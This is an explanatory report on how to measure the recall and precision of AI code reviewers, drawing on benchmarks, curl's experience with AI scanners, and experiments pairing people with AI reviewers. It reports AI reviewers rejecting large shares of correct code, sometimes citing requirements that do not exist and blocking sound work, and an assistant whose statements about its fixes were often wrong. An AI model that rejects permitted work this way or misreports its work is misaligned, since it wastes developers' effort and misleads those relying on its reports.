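The paper reports 82.7% recall, the highest in its comparison on this benchmark. But the system flagged repaired code slightly more often than flawed code. Flagging 84% of samples at random would work about as well. The other settings change how often the system flags code, but the rates for flawed and repaired code rise and fall together.

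When samples are scored in pairs, a pair counts as correct only if the assistant flags the flawed version and passes the repaired one. The main system passed 15% of the repaired samples, so it got at most about 15% of pairs right, below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each sample.

Rajan defends this trade-off because a missed flaw can lead to a breach, while a false alarm only wastes an engineer's time. That argument is fair if flagged samples are more likely than others to be flawed. Here, 48.8% of flagged samples were flawed, compared with 49.5% of all samples, so an engineer would find flaws at about the same rate by checking samples at random.

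Paired tests are harder than everyday use because a repaired function usually still does the risky thing, such as opening a file or building a web address, with one extra check. The false-alarm rate could be well below 85% on code that does nothing risky. But developers of critical systems often need to know whether a repair has worked, and an assistant can't help with that if it can't distinguish the repaired function from the original.

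### Whether the assistant found the true cause

An assistant can also flag the right function for the wrong reason. Sun and colleagues give an example from code that downloads newsgroup messages. A helper function returns a null pointer when asked for zero bytes of memory. The calling function uses that pointer without checking it, and also uses a second pointer that could be null for an unrelated reason. Many benchmarks would count a report about the second pointer as a hit because it identifies the right function and the right type of flaw, even though the developer would fix the second pointer and leave the first.

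ChainVul records a "root cause chain" for each flaw. The chain lists the code statements necessary for the flaw and the conditions that connect them, from where the bad value arises to where it does damage. A report counts as a hit only if it cites every necessary statement and is consistent with the conditions. The benchmark also includes the repaired version of each program, so it can score results on the flawed and repaired versions as a pair.

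To see how much the scoring rule matters, people read 400 reports from four models and judged whether each described the actual flaw. Counting every report as a hit matched their judgments 35% to 58% of the time, depending on the model. Comparing reports with the chain, with GPT-5.5 (2026) as the judge, matched their judgments 66% to 78% of the time, which still leaves at least one report in five scored wrongly. This method seems good enough for ranking models, because human scoring put the four in the same order.

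Sun and colleagues also tracked what the agents had read. The agents had opened 96% of the essential statements for flaws they found and 87% for flaws they missed. So when they missed a flaw, they had usually seen the evidence but failed to recognize the flaw from it.

That seems at odds with the Linux leak, where the agents never identified the relevant function. Repository size may explain the difference, since ChainVul excludes repositories of 200 megabytes or more, while Li's benchmark includes flaws in the Linux kernel. In a very large repository, an agent may never find the evidence it needs to interpret.

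For flaws that required code from outside the patch, giving models that code raised the share of correct pairs by 6 to 16 percentage points.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

An assistant that reviews code against a written requirement can fail in the opposite direction, by objecting to code that is fine. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and asked five models whether the program met the requirement. They asked in three ways: for a bare yes or no, for a verdict with an explanation, and for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program. For GPT-4o (2024) on the 164 tasks of HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, the results were:

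| Request | Faulty programs rejected | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 97.6% | 26.2% |
| With an explanation | 100% | 58.5% |
| With an explanation and a fix | 100% | 73.2% |

Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive case, so they call rejections of correct code false negatives. For a defect finder, these are false alarms. With defects as the positive case, the reviewer in the last row has perfect recall but is the worst of the three, because it rejected nearly everything.

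Asking GPT-4o for an explanation made it less likely to pass faulty code, but also encouraged it to look for faults to explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) changed less when asked to explain, going from rejecting 26% of correct HumanEval programs to rejecting 36%. On MBPP, a second set of exercises, it rejected 59% of correct programs even when asked only for a yes or no. Mistral Small 3.1 (2025) rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain itself, and more when it also had to supply a fix.

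About half of the mistaken rejections were based on a logic error that didn't exist. Another 14% were based on a requirement that wasn't in the task description. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, since a short task description can be ambiguous, but ambiguity can hardly explain rates this high.

The models are old and the programs are short, so the percentages are little guide to how current assistants perform on a repository. The effect of the wording is more likely to persist. Review instructions often assume a bug exists, and the Reflexion prompt in CR-Bench-v2 tells the model that its previous review probably missed important bugs. If a developer accepts a repair to code that was already correct, the change may introduce a defect.

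### Leaked answers and wrong labels

A known defect is by definition one that somebody has written about. Problem reports and fixes for open-source projects are public, so a model may have read them in training and may name the defect from memory. Suppose that 60 of the 100 defects in a benchmark were in a model's training data, and that the model finds 95% of those and 40% of the rest. Its recall on the benchmark is 73%. On new code it would be 40%. (These numbers are invented. Korda and Evron cite a study in which models passed leaked programming tasks up to 4.9 times as often as others.)

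Some benchmarks reveal the answers more directly. File names in the Juliet test suite, a collection of more than 80,000 artificial cases for testing analysers, include the type of flaw.

Wrong labels are the other common problem. Many datasets label each function changed by a security fix as flawed, but a fix may also tidy up harmless functions, which then get the wrong label. Korda and Evron cite an audit of widely used datasets in which between 20% and 71% of the labels were inaccurate, and between 17% and 99% of the samples were duplicates. If developers train a detector on one part of such a dataset and test it on another, many of the same functions appear in both parts. The detector can also learn the pattern behind the labelling errors and score well on test data with the same pattern.

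The best-known demonstration comes from PrimeVul, a 2024 dataset with stricter labels and fewer duplicates. By Rajan's account, one model with 7 billion parameters scored 68.26% on the older BigVul dataset and 3.09% on PrimeVul. These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, so they don't show how far recall alone fell. BigVul consists of real code, although Rajan describes it as synthetic. A result from a detector of that generation isn't evidence about the agents of late 2026, but the drop shows how much of a score can come from the dataset.

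Researchers can guard against leaks by altering the test programs, as Chang and Khan did with industrial controllers, or by using new code. In the live part of their study, Li and colleagues used versions later than the models' reported knowledge cutoffs for 21 of the 24 projects, although a new version of an old project is still mostly old code. They also read the agents' sessions and found no sign that the agents relied on published descriptions of the flaws.

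Korda and Evron prefer to judge a tool by the previously unknown flaws it discovers, which largely removes the worry about memorised answers. Their company's tool, OpenAnt, writes an attack for each suspected flaw and runs it in an isolated container. A successful attack is strong evidence that the flaw is real. As with the CryptoLib discovery, though, such discoveries can't produce a recall figure, and Korda and Evron are not neutral about how to test their own company's tool.

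### How known defects can understate ability

Tests on known defects can also underrate an assistant, because it may report a real defect that isn't on the list. Li and colleagues counted such reports as false alarms in their benchmark, though they acknowledge some may have been genuine. In the March version of CR-Bench, only 3% to 5% of comments identified the listed defect, but the figure could hardly have been high because each change had only one listed defect.

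The results for Codex fit this objection. On the benchmark, 46% of its warnings matched a known flaw, but on live projects, where each warning was assessed individually, 80% were judged real. Claude Code's results don't fit, because its figure was lower on live projects (21%) than on the benchmark (31%). Real flaws missing from the benchmarks' lists may explain part of the low precision measured on them, but not all of it.

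GPT-5.2's other findings don't explain its low recall, because it still found only a third of the listed defects. The defects listed in CR-Bench-v2 may not be typical, however, because they are the ones that got past reviewers and later bothered a user enough to report them. An assistant might do much better on the mistakes that reviewers catch every day, which would be useful to an ordinary company. Makers of critical systems already have people and tools to catch those mistakes. They would add an assistant mainly to find the defects that slip through, so the benchmark is more relevant to them.

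A stronger objection is that the CR-Bench-v2 reviewers couldn't look beyond the changed lines or run a test. Most developers would also review badly under those conditions. Codex and Claude Code could search the whole repository and run commands, and they found 62% and 72% of the flaws in Li's benchmark. Those were different defects, so the comparison is loose. The best models in CR-Bench-v2 also date from 2025, and SecPRBench showed a large gain between two OpenAI models from 2026. The one-third result is probably well below what the best current agents would achieve on the same 174 cases.

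A fair correction for unlisted defects needs additions to the reference set from a separate search, by people or a quite different tool, that would find some of the unlisted defects the assistant missed. Adding only the assistant's own confirmed finds raises its score while leaving out those misses. Suppose an assistant finds 33 of 100 listed defects, and reviewers confirm another 60 that it reported. Adding those 60 would raise its score from 33% to 58% (93 out of 160), even though the reference set would still contain none of the unlisted defects it missed.

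## Evidence from assistants in everyday use

When a company uses an assistant on its own code, developers can judge the assistant's comments one by one, so everyday use can give a fair picture of precision. Unlike benchmarks, it also shows how many warnings arrive in a week, how long people spend checking them and whether they act on them. But it rarely shows recall, because nobody has a full list of the defects in the code.

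### OpenAI's code reviewer

An assistant reviews every pull request that OpenAI's engineers open. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* how they trained the system as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (both 2025).

Most earlier reviewers saw little more than the changed lines, like the models in CR-Bench-v2. The OpenAI team reports that giving GPT-5 (2025) access to the whole repository and letting it run code improved both recall and precision. When people judged its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than before. Training a model specifically for review helped further. With only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but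 also raised many false alarms.

The team could also trade recall against precision by changing the instructions, which ranged from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible. They chose to give up some recall, because developers ignore or bypass a noisy reviewer. By their reasoning, a comment is worth making if this sum is positive:

P(correct) × saving from the fix − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × damage from a false alarm

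The answer depends heavily on what a bug would cost. Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes, a false alarm does damage worth another 20 minutes, and catching a real bug saves two hours. A comment is then worth making if it is at least 21% likely to be right. If the bug could shut down a plant and catching it would save 1,000 hours, the threshold drops to 0.05%, or one in 2,000. (These costs are invented.)

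A reviewer with such a low threshold could overwhelm its readers with false alarms, and the formula doesn't account for readers losing patience. But a threshold that suits OpenAI's engineers is probably too high for a maker of braking systems. That company could ask the reviewer for more findings, though it would then need to measure precision and recall again.

### How often authors act on a comment

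When OpenAI's reviewer comments, the author changes the code in 52.7% of cases. This is a good sign that the comments are useful, but the rate, like the usefulness scores in CR-Bench-v2, does not account for defects the reviewer did not comment on.

Reviewers with the same action rate can have very different recall. For example, two reviewers might check the same code, which contains 400 defects. One makes 100 comments and the code's authors act on 53. The other makes 600 and they act on 318. Both have an action rate of 53%, but if each change fixes a different defect, the first reviewer's recall is 13% and the second's is 80%.

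The action rate isn't precision either. An author may accept a mistaken comment, or ignore a correct one because the problem is trivial.

OpenAI also found that authors acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and 53% of those on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer works about as well on both, but acknowledge that the two kinds of pull request may differ.

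In a separate, less reassuring test, the team measured the reviewer's recall on known issues from OpenAI's codebase while varying how much compute it could use. The reviewer found a substantial share of the issues even with little compute, but it consistently found more in human-written code than in code by Codex. The known issues were all ones that an earlier review model had flagged and people had confirmed, so the test doesn't measure whether the new reviewer finds issues the earlier one missed.

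Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes now need a bug fix later, which is the observation closest to what a safety engineer would want. They give no figure, and the models and the engineers' habits may have changed over the same period. They also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

### Many real bugs, few real vulnerabilities

curl is a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has 30 billion installations, including some in cars and medical devices. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, credits AI tools with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit. He considers these tools significantly better than any traditional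 code analyser.

In May 2026 the curl project received the results of a scan with Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which Anthropic had held back from general release because of its hacking ability. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug.

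Six months later Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects, sent curl a much longer list. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the team's initial verdicts. (He doesn't think Anthropic states which model the service uses.)

| | Mythos Preview, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | 1 (20%) | 5 (11%) |
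| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |

Only 11% of OSS Scanner's 45 reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, but 41 (91%) described a real problem, so the tool is much more precise at finding bugs than at identifying vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview also described about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with very few false alarms. The two tools' confirmation rates aren't comparable, because one is based on only five reports and curl had meanwhile raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

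One of the four remaining OSS Scanner reports recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the flaw the report warned about. But in September, a researcher using OSS Scanner had found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. Under rare conditions, the vulnerability could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

Accurate reports still take a lot of work to handle. By late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost all his days on them. Invented reports, once a serious nuisance, had practically disappeared. High precision doesn't keep the workload manageable if an assistant can produce correct but minor findings faster than people can deal with them.

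### More findings or more searching

A jump in known vulnerabilities doesn't necessarily mean that assistants have become better at finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counts high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, when selected organisations got access to Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May.

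But those organisations were also searching much harder. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Epoch AI therefore concludes that the model's practical advantage in finding vulnerabilities is unclear, although it was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting known ones. People reviewing its reports benefited more clearly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

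Epoch AI also uses curl as evidence. It says the scan produced four false positives, but Stenberg counts three false positives and one ordinary bug. More importantly, it infers from the single confirmed vulnerability that earlier AI tools had apparently found everything Mythos Preview could have found. One scan is weak evidence for this inference, because the same model can find quite different things on different runs.

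### The flaw that Claude found on the third attempt

UDisks is a Linux service that manages disks and runs with full administrator rights. In early 2026, its developers used Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) to review UDisks and a related library, together about 100,000 lines of C. They fixed more than 200 issues. The largest group was memory leaks and other mishandled resources, mostly in error-handling code, which automated tests seldom reach.

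None of these was a serious security flaw, so the developers tested Claude on two they already knew about. The functions for backing up and restoring the header of an encrypted disk did not check whether the user had permission. Two developers had reviewed the change that introduced the problem without noticing it.

Claude also missed the problem in its first two reviews, which used general instructions. The developers then started a new session and asked Claude to focus on security. In this third review, Claude reported the missing checks in both functions and rated the problem critical.

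Its recall on these two flaws was therefore either 0% or 100%, depending on the attempt. The developers tried again because they already knew about the flaws. With unfamiliar code, they would have had two reviews that reported no problem with permissions and little reason to run a third.

Small changes in wording affected other reviews too. When the developers asked for a code review of UDisks, Claude praised the project and reported no critical issues. When they asked it to report any issues or bugs, it listed 16, three of them high priority. It also ignored the test code unless they asked about it.

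Claude tended to stop after a certain number of findings. Once the developers had fixed those, another run would report new ones, until hardly any real issues were left to report. This resembles the count bias that Pushkar and colleagues described, and suggests that running the assistant again after fixing the reported flaws finds some of the defects it missed earlier. Some may still remain, since an assistant can stop reporting new defects before it has found them all.

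### Errors corrected before anyone sees them

Most studies of real projects start from commits, the versions that developers save to the repository, so they miss errors that an assistant makes and corrects between commits. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, looked for these errors in the development history of Extractor, a 21,000-line Python tool. Claude Sonnet wrote the whole tool, including the tests.

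Leith searched the session transcripts for tests that failed, then passed after Claude had edited something. In some of these cases, Claude had broken the code on purpose to check that a test would fail. Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) separated these deliberate breaks from real errors, and a person checked every case that it classed as an error.

Of 105 code-generation events with full transcripts, 15 (14.3%) contained an error that Claude corrected before committing the code. Eight of the errors were in the tests and four were in the program. In the other three cases, Claude had changed the code correctly but had not updated the tests to match.

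The 14.3% counts only errors that the tests caught. If Claude misunderstood what the program should do, its tests could contain the same mistake, as GPT-5.5's properties did in PLCWorld. The true share of events with an error could therefore be higher. By this count, however, only 3.8% of events had an error in the program itself.

Leith also checked what Claude told its user and found at least one factual error in roughly one response in four or five. Claude's claims were 94.3% accurate when it reported or verified a fact, but 79.4% accurate when it proposed a design fix. Developers who rely on an assistant's account of whether a fix will work can expect that account to be wrong fairly often.

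### Little public evidence from critical systems

None of these accounts comes from the control software of a plant, vehicle or aircraft. ABB tried Spec2Control on real plant projects but published no figures for them. There is therefore little public evidence on how assistants perform in critical systems.

curl does reach critical sectors as a component. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), Stenberg describes a meeting with a large US power infrastructure company that had found a vulnerable copy of curl's library on a Windows machine and wanted help upgrading it. He couldn't help, because another application had installed the file and only its maker could safely replace it. But curl's severity ratings describe security risks in a general-purpose library, and don't indicate whether a flaw could injure someone at a power company.

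Collecting incidents isn't enough to measure recall, because calculating a miss rate requires knowing which defective changes an assistant checked, including those that never caused an incident. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) gathered examples of failures in deployed software until they saw a pattern. They say their examples show that such failures happen, but not how often.

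### Tracing escaped defects back

An operator can estimate how many defects the assistant misses by investigating every defect found after its check. Developers work out when each defect entered the code, then look up whether the assistant reviewed that version and what it reported.

curl publishes enough information to try this roughly for the Mythos Preview scan. Version 8.20.0 came out on 29 April 2026, a week before the scan report. curl later listed 18 vulnerabilities in that version, presumably including the one from the scan. One of them had been in the code since March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. At least nine more came to light after the June release: curl's *CVE-2026-18924* and eight in the data that curl (2026) published in October.

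That makes at least 27 vulnerabilities. The scan had reported one of them as a vulnerability, a recall of about 4%. At least six of the 27 are memory errors, but the scan had reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

The 4% is a rough estimate. The scanned code was not exactly version 8.20.0, and curl might have later classed some of the ordinary bugs in the scan report as vulnerabilities. All but four of the 27 are low severity, and some are very unlikely to matter, such as *CVE-2026-10536*, which requires an extremely rarely used option. Earlier tools had also removed many of the easier flaws, so the remaining ones were harder to find than those present a year before.

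Even so, the later discoveries weaken Epoch AI's reading of the single finding, because there was plenty left to find and the scan missed most of it. It is unknown whether Mythos Preview would have found more with further runs.

Estimates like this normally start too high because they leave out defects that nobody has found yet. They also depend on how hard people look. curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in its June release and 22 in its October one, but only nine in the release between them. The maintainers had refused vulnerability reports throughout July to get some rest, which probably explains part of the dip. A specialised controller could likewise have a long clean record because no outside researcher can examine it.

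Automated tracing can also attribute a defect to the wrong change, as in CR-Bench-v2. Leith gives the example of a change that only reformatted the code. For serious defects, an engineer should check the result by hand.

### Auditing code that the assistant passed

Operators can look for missed defects before they surface by having experts thoroughly examine a random sample of the changes that the assistant passed.

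Suppose that in a year the assistant correctly flags 400 defective changes and passes 10,000 others without comment. Auditors examine 300 of the passed changes and find that three, or 1%, are defective, which suggests about 100 defective changes among the 10,000. The assistant's recall would then be 400 ÷ 500, or 80%. This estimate is imprecise because the auditors found only three defective changes. The 95% confidence interval for the share of passed changes that are defective is about 0.2% to 2.9%, so recall could be as low as 58% or as high as 95%.

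The auditors will miss some defects too. If they notice only half, the assistant's estimated misses double to 200 and its recall drops to 67%. The auditors should not know which changes the assistant passed, since that might make them less careful. Mixing in some changes it flagged helps hide this.

Random audits are inefficient when misses are rare. If one passed change in 1,000 is defective, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. The operator can get more from the same effort by sampling heavily from code where a miss could injure someone, and reporting that recall separately. To estimate recall for the whole project, it then has to weight each group by its size. (Planting known defects is quicker, but measures recall on artificial ones.)

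### Running the assistant silently

Before relying on an assistant, an operator can run it alongside the existing reviews and tests without showing developers the results. The operator records the assistant's findings for each change and later compares them with the defects that the existing process found. If reviewers and testers found 200 defects and the assistant flagged 150 of them, its recall on those defects is 75%.

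Hiding the results from developers is essential because they would otherwise fix many of the 150 defects before testing began. The later tests would then find mostly defects that the assistant had missed, making its recall look far too low. Developers might also check their own work less carefully because they expected the assistant to catch mistakes.

An operator can't knowingly release a dangerous defect for an experiment, so someone outside the development team should open the assistant's log after the existing checks finish but before the product ships, and report anything serious. The log also shows which real defects those checks missed. Defects that both the assistant and the checks missed remain unknown, although capture-recapture can give a rough estimate of how many there are.

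The operator needs to record the model version, the instructions and the code the assistant could see, even for changes it did not comment on. At UDisks, a different prompt and a fresh session turned two misses into two correct findings. A trial therefore has to use the same instructions and number of runs that developers will use afterwards, and the operator should repeat it when the supplier changes the model.

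## What human reviewers and second checks add

Human review catches defects that an assistant missed only if the reviewer searches the code again and notices those particular defects. A reviewer who only goes through the assistant's warnings can dismiss false alarms but cannot find what the assistant missed.

### How often two checks miss the same defect

Suppose an assistant misses 10% of defects, and so does the person who reviews its code. If their misses are independent, 1% of defects (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. If they tend to miss the same defects, more than 1% do.

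For checks with miss rates *a* and *b*, the covariance of their misses is P(both miss) − *ab*. The correlation *r* is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(*a*(1 − *a*)) and √(*b*(1 − *b*)). Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

If the assistant and the human reviewer each miss 10% of defects, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%, of defects. Out of 1,000 defects, 37 get past both checks, compared with 10 if the misses were independent. The reviewer misses 37% of the defects that the assistant missed, compared with 10% of all defects.

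Two checks can be this strongly correlated without influencing each other. Suppose 27 of every 100 defects are hard, and each check misses 37% of the hard ones and none of the others. Each check then misses 10% of all defects. Even if they miss hard defects independently of each other, both will miss the same 3.7 of every 100 defects (27 × 0.37 × 0.37).

Critical systems often need very low failure rates, and at those rates even a slight correlation between failures accounts for most of the chance that redundant programs fail together. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 demands, independence would make them fail together once in 100 million. A correlation of 0.01 raises that to about once in a million. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at such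 low rates.

### Separately written programs that fail together

The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

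Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of all faults appeared in at least two programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes the one-off mistakes and leaves the shared ones. If they are right about testing, a reviewer who checks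 the code after testing is left mostly with defects that people tend to overlook.

Advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested one application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and had concluded only that voting may help less than the theory predicts.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with language models in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They collected 48 working programs, written to the original specification by five agent systems in three programming languages. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both 2026). At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit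 inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can contain them if the triangle they form is long and flat. This mistake appeared in programs from different vendors and in different languages.

Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. More than half of the single-program average comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, which any two better programs would outvote. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, on about 416 inputs on average and never more than 419, because voting removed the individual mistakes but not the shared one. All 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex passed every test, so any one of them would have done better than the average group, though nobody could have known that in advance.

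### A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first

Reviewers may also search less well once they have seen an assistant's findings. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper from March 2026, models this for hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product could hurt someone. The running example is a robot that looks after elderly people at home. After an engineer has read the AI's list of hazards, four mechanisms reduce the share of the remaining hazards that the engineer finds:

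- The list frames the problem. If it is mostly about collisions and mechanical failures, the engineer may not think about how a person with dementia would react to the robot. This leaves 80% of the engineer's ability.
- Checking listed items is easier than looking for missing ones, so only 30% of the effort goes into new hazards.
- Engineers doubt hazards that the AI didn't mention, and keep only 70% of them.
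- Managers see the AI finish a draft in minutes and shorten the schedule to 60% of the original time.

Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. If the AI finds a share *A* of the hazards and the engineer working alone would find a share *H*, together they find

*A* + (1 − *A*) × 0.10 × *H*.

If an AI finds 65% and an engineer working alone finds 85%, the two together find only 68% with all four mechanisms in effect. Without any of the mechanisms, they would find 95%.

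Siddique says the AI breaks even when it finds 74% of the hazards, but the paper's formula gives 84%. Under these assumptions, the AI has to be almost as good as the engineer before the engineer can safely start from its list.

The paper compares this arrangement with three others, using the same 65% and 85%:

| Arrangement | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| The AI makes a list, then one person reviews it | 68% |
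| A person does the analysis, and the AI only formats and cross-references it | 84% |
| Three people and the AI work separately, then merge their lists | 88% |
| A person makes a list, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

All of these percentages rest on assumed values. Siddique calls those values illustrative, says nobody has measured them in safety engineering, and asks for experiments to measure them.

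The ranking is also less secure than the table suggests. The 68% for letting the AI go first includes the effect of the shortened schedule, but the 90% for letting the person go first doesn't, even though the paper says that lost time would weaken the person's initial analysis too. If the schedule were shortened in both arrangements, letting the person go first would give 67%, about the same as letting the AI go first. If it were shortened in neither, the figures would be 90% for the person going first and 70% for the AI. The advantage of letting the person go first therefore depends on giving them enough time for their initial analysis.

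The formula gives 88% with three people and 84% with one. The 84% can't be right, because it is less than that person finds alone, and the merged list contains everything the person found.

Much of the damage in the AI-first case comes from assuming that a reviewer who spends 30% of the effort on new hazards finds only 30% as many. This is probably too pessimistic, because the first hour of a search usually turns up more than the last. Hazard analysis also differs from code review in that nobody can run a test to see whether a list of hazards is complete, while a code reviewer can compile the program, test it and compare it with its requirements.

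The general worry has some experimental support. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 management consultants in which AI assistance made performance 19 percentage points worse on work beyond the AI's abilities.

### Experiments with people reviewing code

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* summarises the experiment most relevant to code, which involved expert developers. Reviews written by a language model redirected the developers' attention, and the developers found more low-severity issues. However, they did not find more high-severity issues, work faster or feel more confident. This is far milder than Siddique's example, where the reviewer does worse overall. The result is still discouraging for makers of critical systems, who would use an assistant mainly to find serious defects.

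An industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, mentioned in the same source, found that developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained of faulty and irrelevant ones. Pull requests also took longer to close on average.

Other work did find an improvement. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained models to criticise model-written code. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), these critics caught more bugs than people working without help, and evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. A person working with a critic did so less often than the critic alone, so part of the person's contribution in that experiment was better precision.

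People might compensate by looking harder at code they know a model wrote. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tested this in an eye-tracking experiment with four Python files of about 77 lines each, containing planted faults. People had written all the code, but each participant saw some passages labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. As the title indicates, participants spent more time on the labelled passages but scrutinised them no more closely.

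Developers also seem to like seeing the AI review first, the arrangement that comes out worst in Siddique's model. At the Swedish company WirelessCar, researchers tried one tool that presented an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers generally preferred the first, though it depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show which tool helped them find more defects.

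None of these experiments used control software. To settle the question for a brake controller, researchers would have to give comparable engineers the same code, containing known dangerous defects, and vary only whether and when the engineers saw the assistant's findings.

### A model that reviews patches after the tests

Many teams now use a second model as the reviewer. The useful measure of such a reviewer is its recall on defects that earlier checks missed. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured this in November 2026, using 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django. All 90 passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong.

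Three models reviewed each patch at three levels of effort. They could read the whole repository and write and run their own tests.

| Model (all 2026) | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Even at the best setting, the reviewers let through 45% of the wrong patches. False alarms were fairly rare, with the reviewers rejecting about 9% of the correct patches across all nine combinations of model and effort.

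A reviewer like this is still worth having. By the researchers' count, about 17% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. If a reviewer accepts 45% of those and 91% of the correct ones, about 9% of the patches it accepts will be wrong. The review costs well under a dollar per patch and roughly halves the share of wrong patches, which is much less than the tenfold reduction people may expect from a second check with 90% recall.

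The labels are a weak point because, for 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the stricter test may require something that the original problem report didn't ask for. The reviewer may have been right to accept some of them. Without those 32, the study no longer shows that more effort reduces mistakes. Shen and colleagues also develop a product that reviews patches in this way, though their results don't make it look good.

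### Planted defects in an astrophysics toolkit

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a system for analysing X-rays from black holes. The system's agents write their own analysis tools, and each new tool has to pass automatic checks that run its tests and scan it for signs of invented data. Code written by one company's model is then reviewed by another company's model.

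In November 2026 Zhou reported planting 65 defects in the toolkit, such as a flipped sign or a confusion of degrees and radians, and submitting them along with 69 sound changes. The automatic checks stopped 18 defects. The reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), rejected 46 of the remaining 47, 44 of them because of the planted defect. Together the checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects, or 98%, and the lower end of the interval is about 92%.

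GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected 40 of the 69 sound changes. If one change in 20 were defective, then out of 1,000 changes it would correctly reject about 49 and wrongly reject about 551, so only 8% of its rejections would be right. Most of the sound changes it rejected did have real weaknesses, usually in their tests, so the objections had some value, but they can also stop useful work. In three of ten trials with Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) as the author, the agents used all five of their submissions without getting the reviewer's approval.

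Zhou compared eight models as reviewers. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound changes. The three GPT models were at the high end of both ranges.

Zhou also switched off one check at a time:

| Checks in use | Defects that got through, of 65 |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| All except the scan | 0 |
| All except the tool's own tests | 0 |
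| All except the model's review | 46 |

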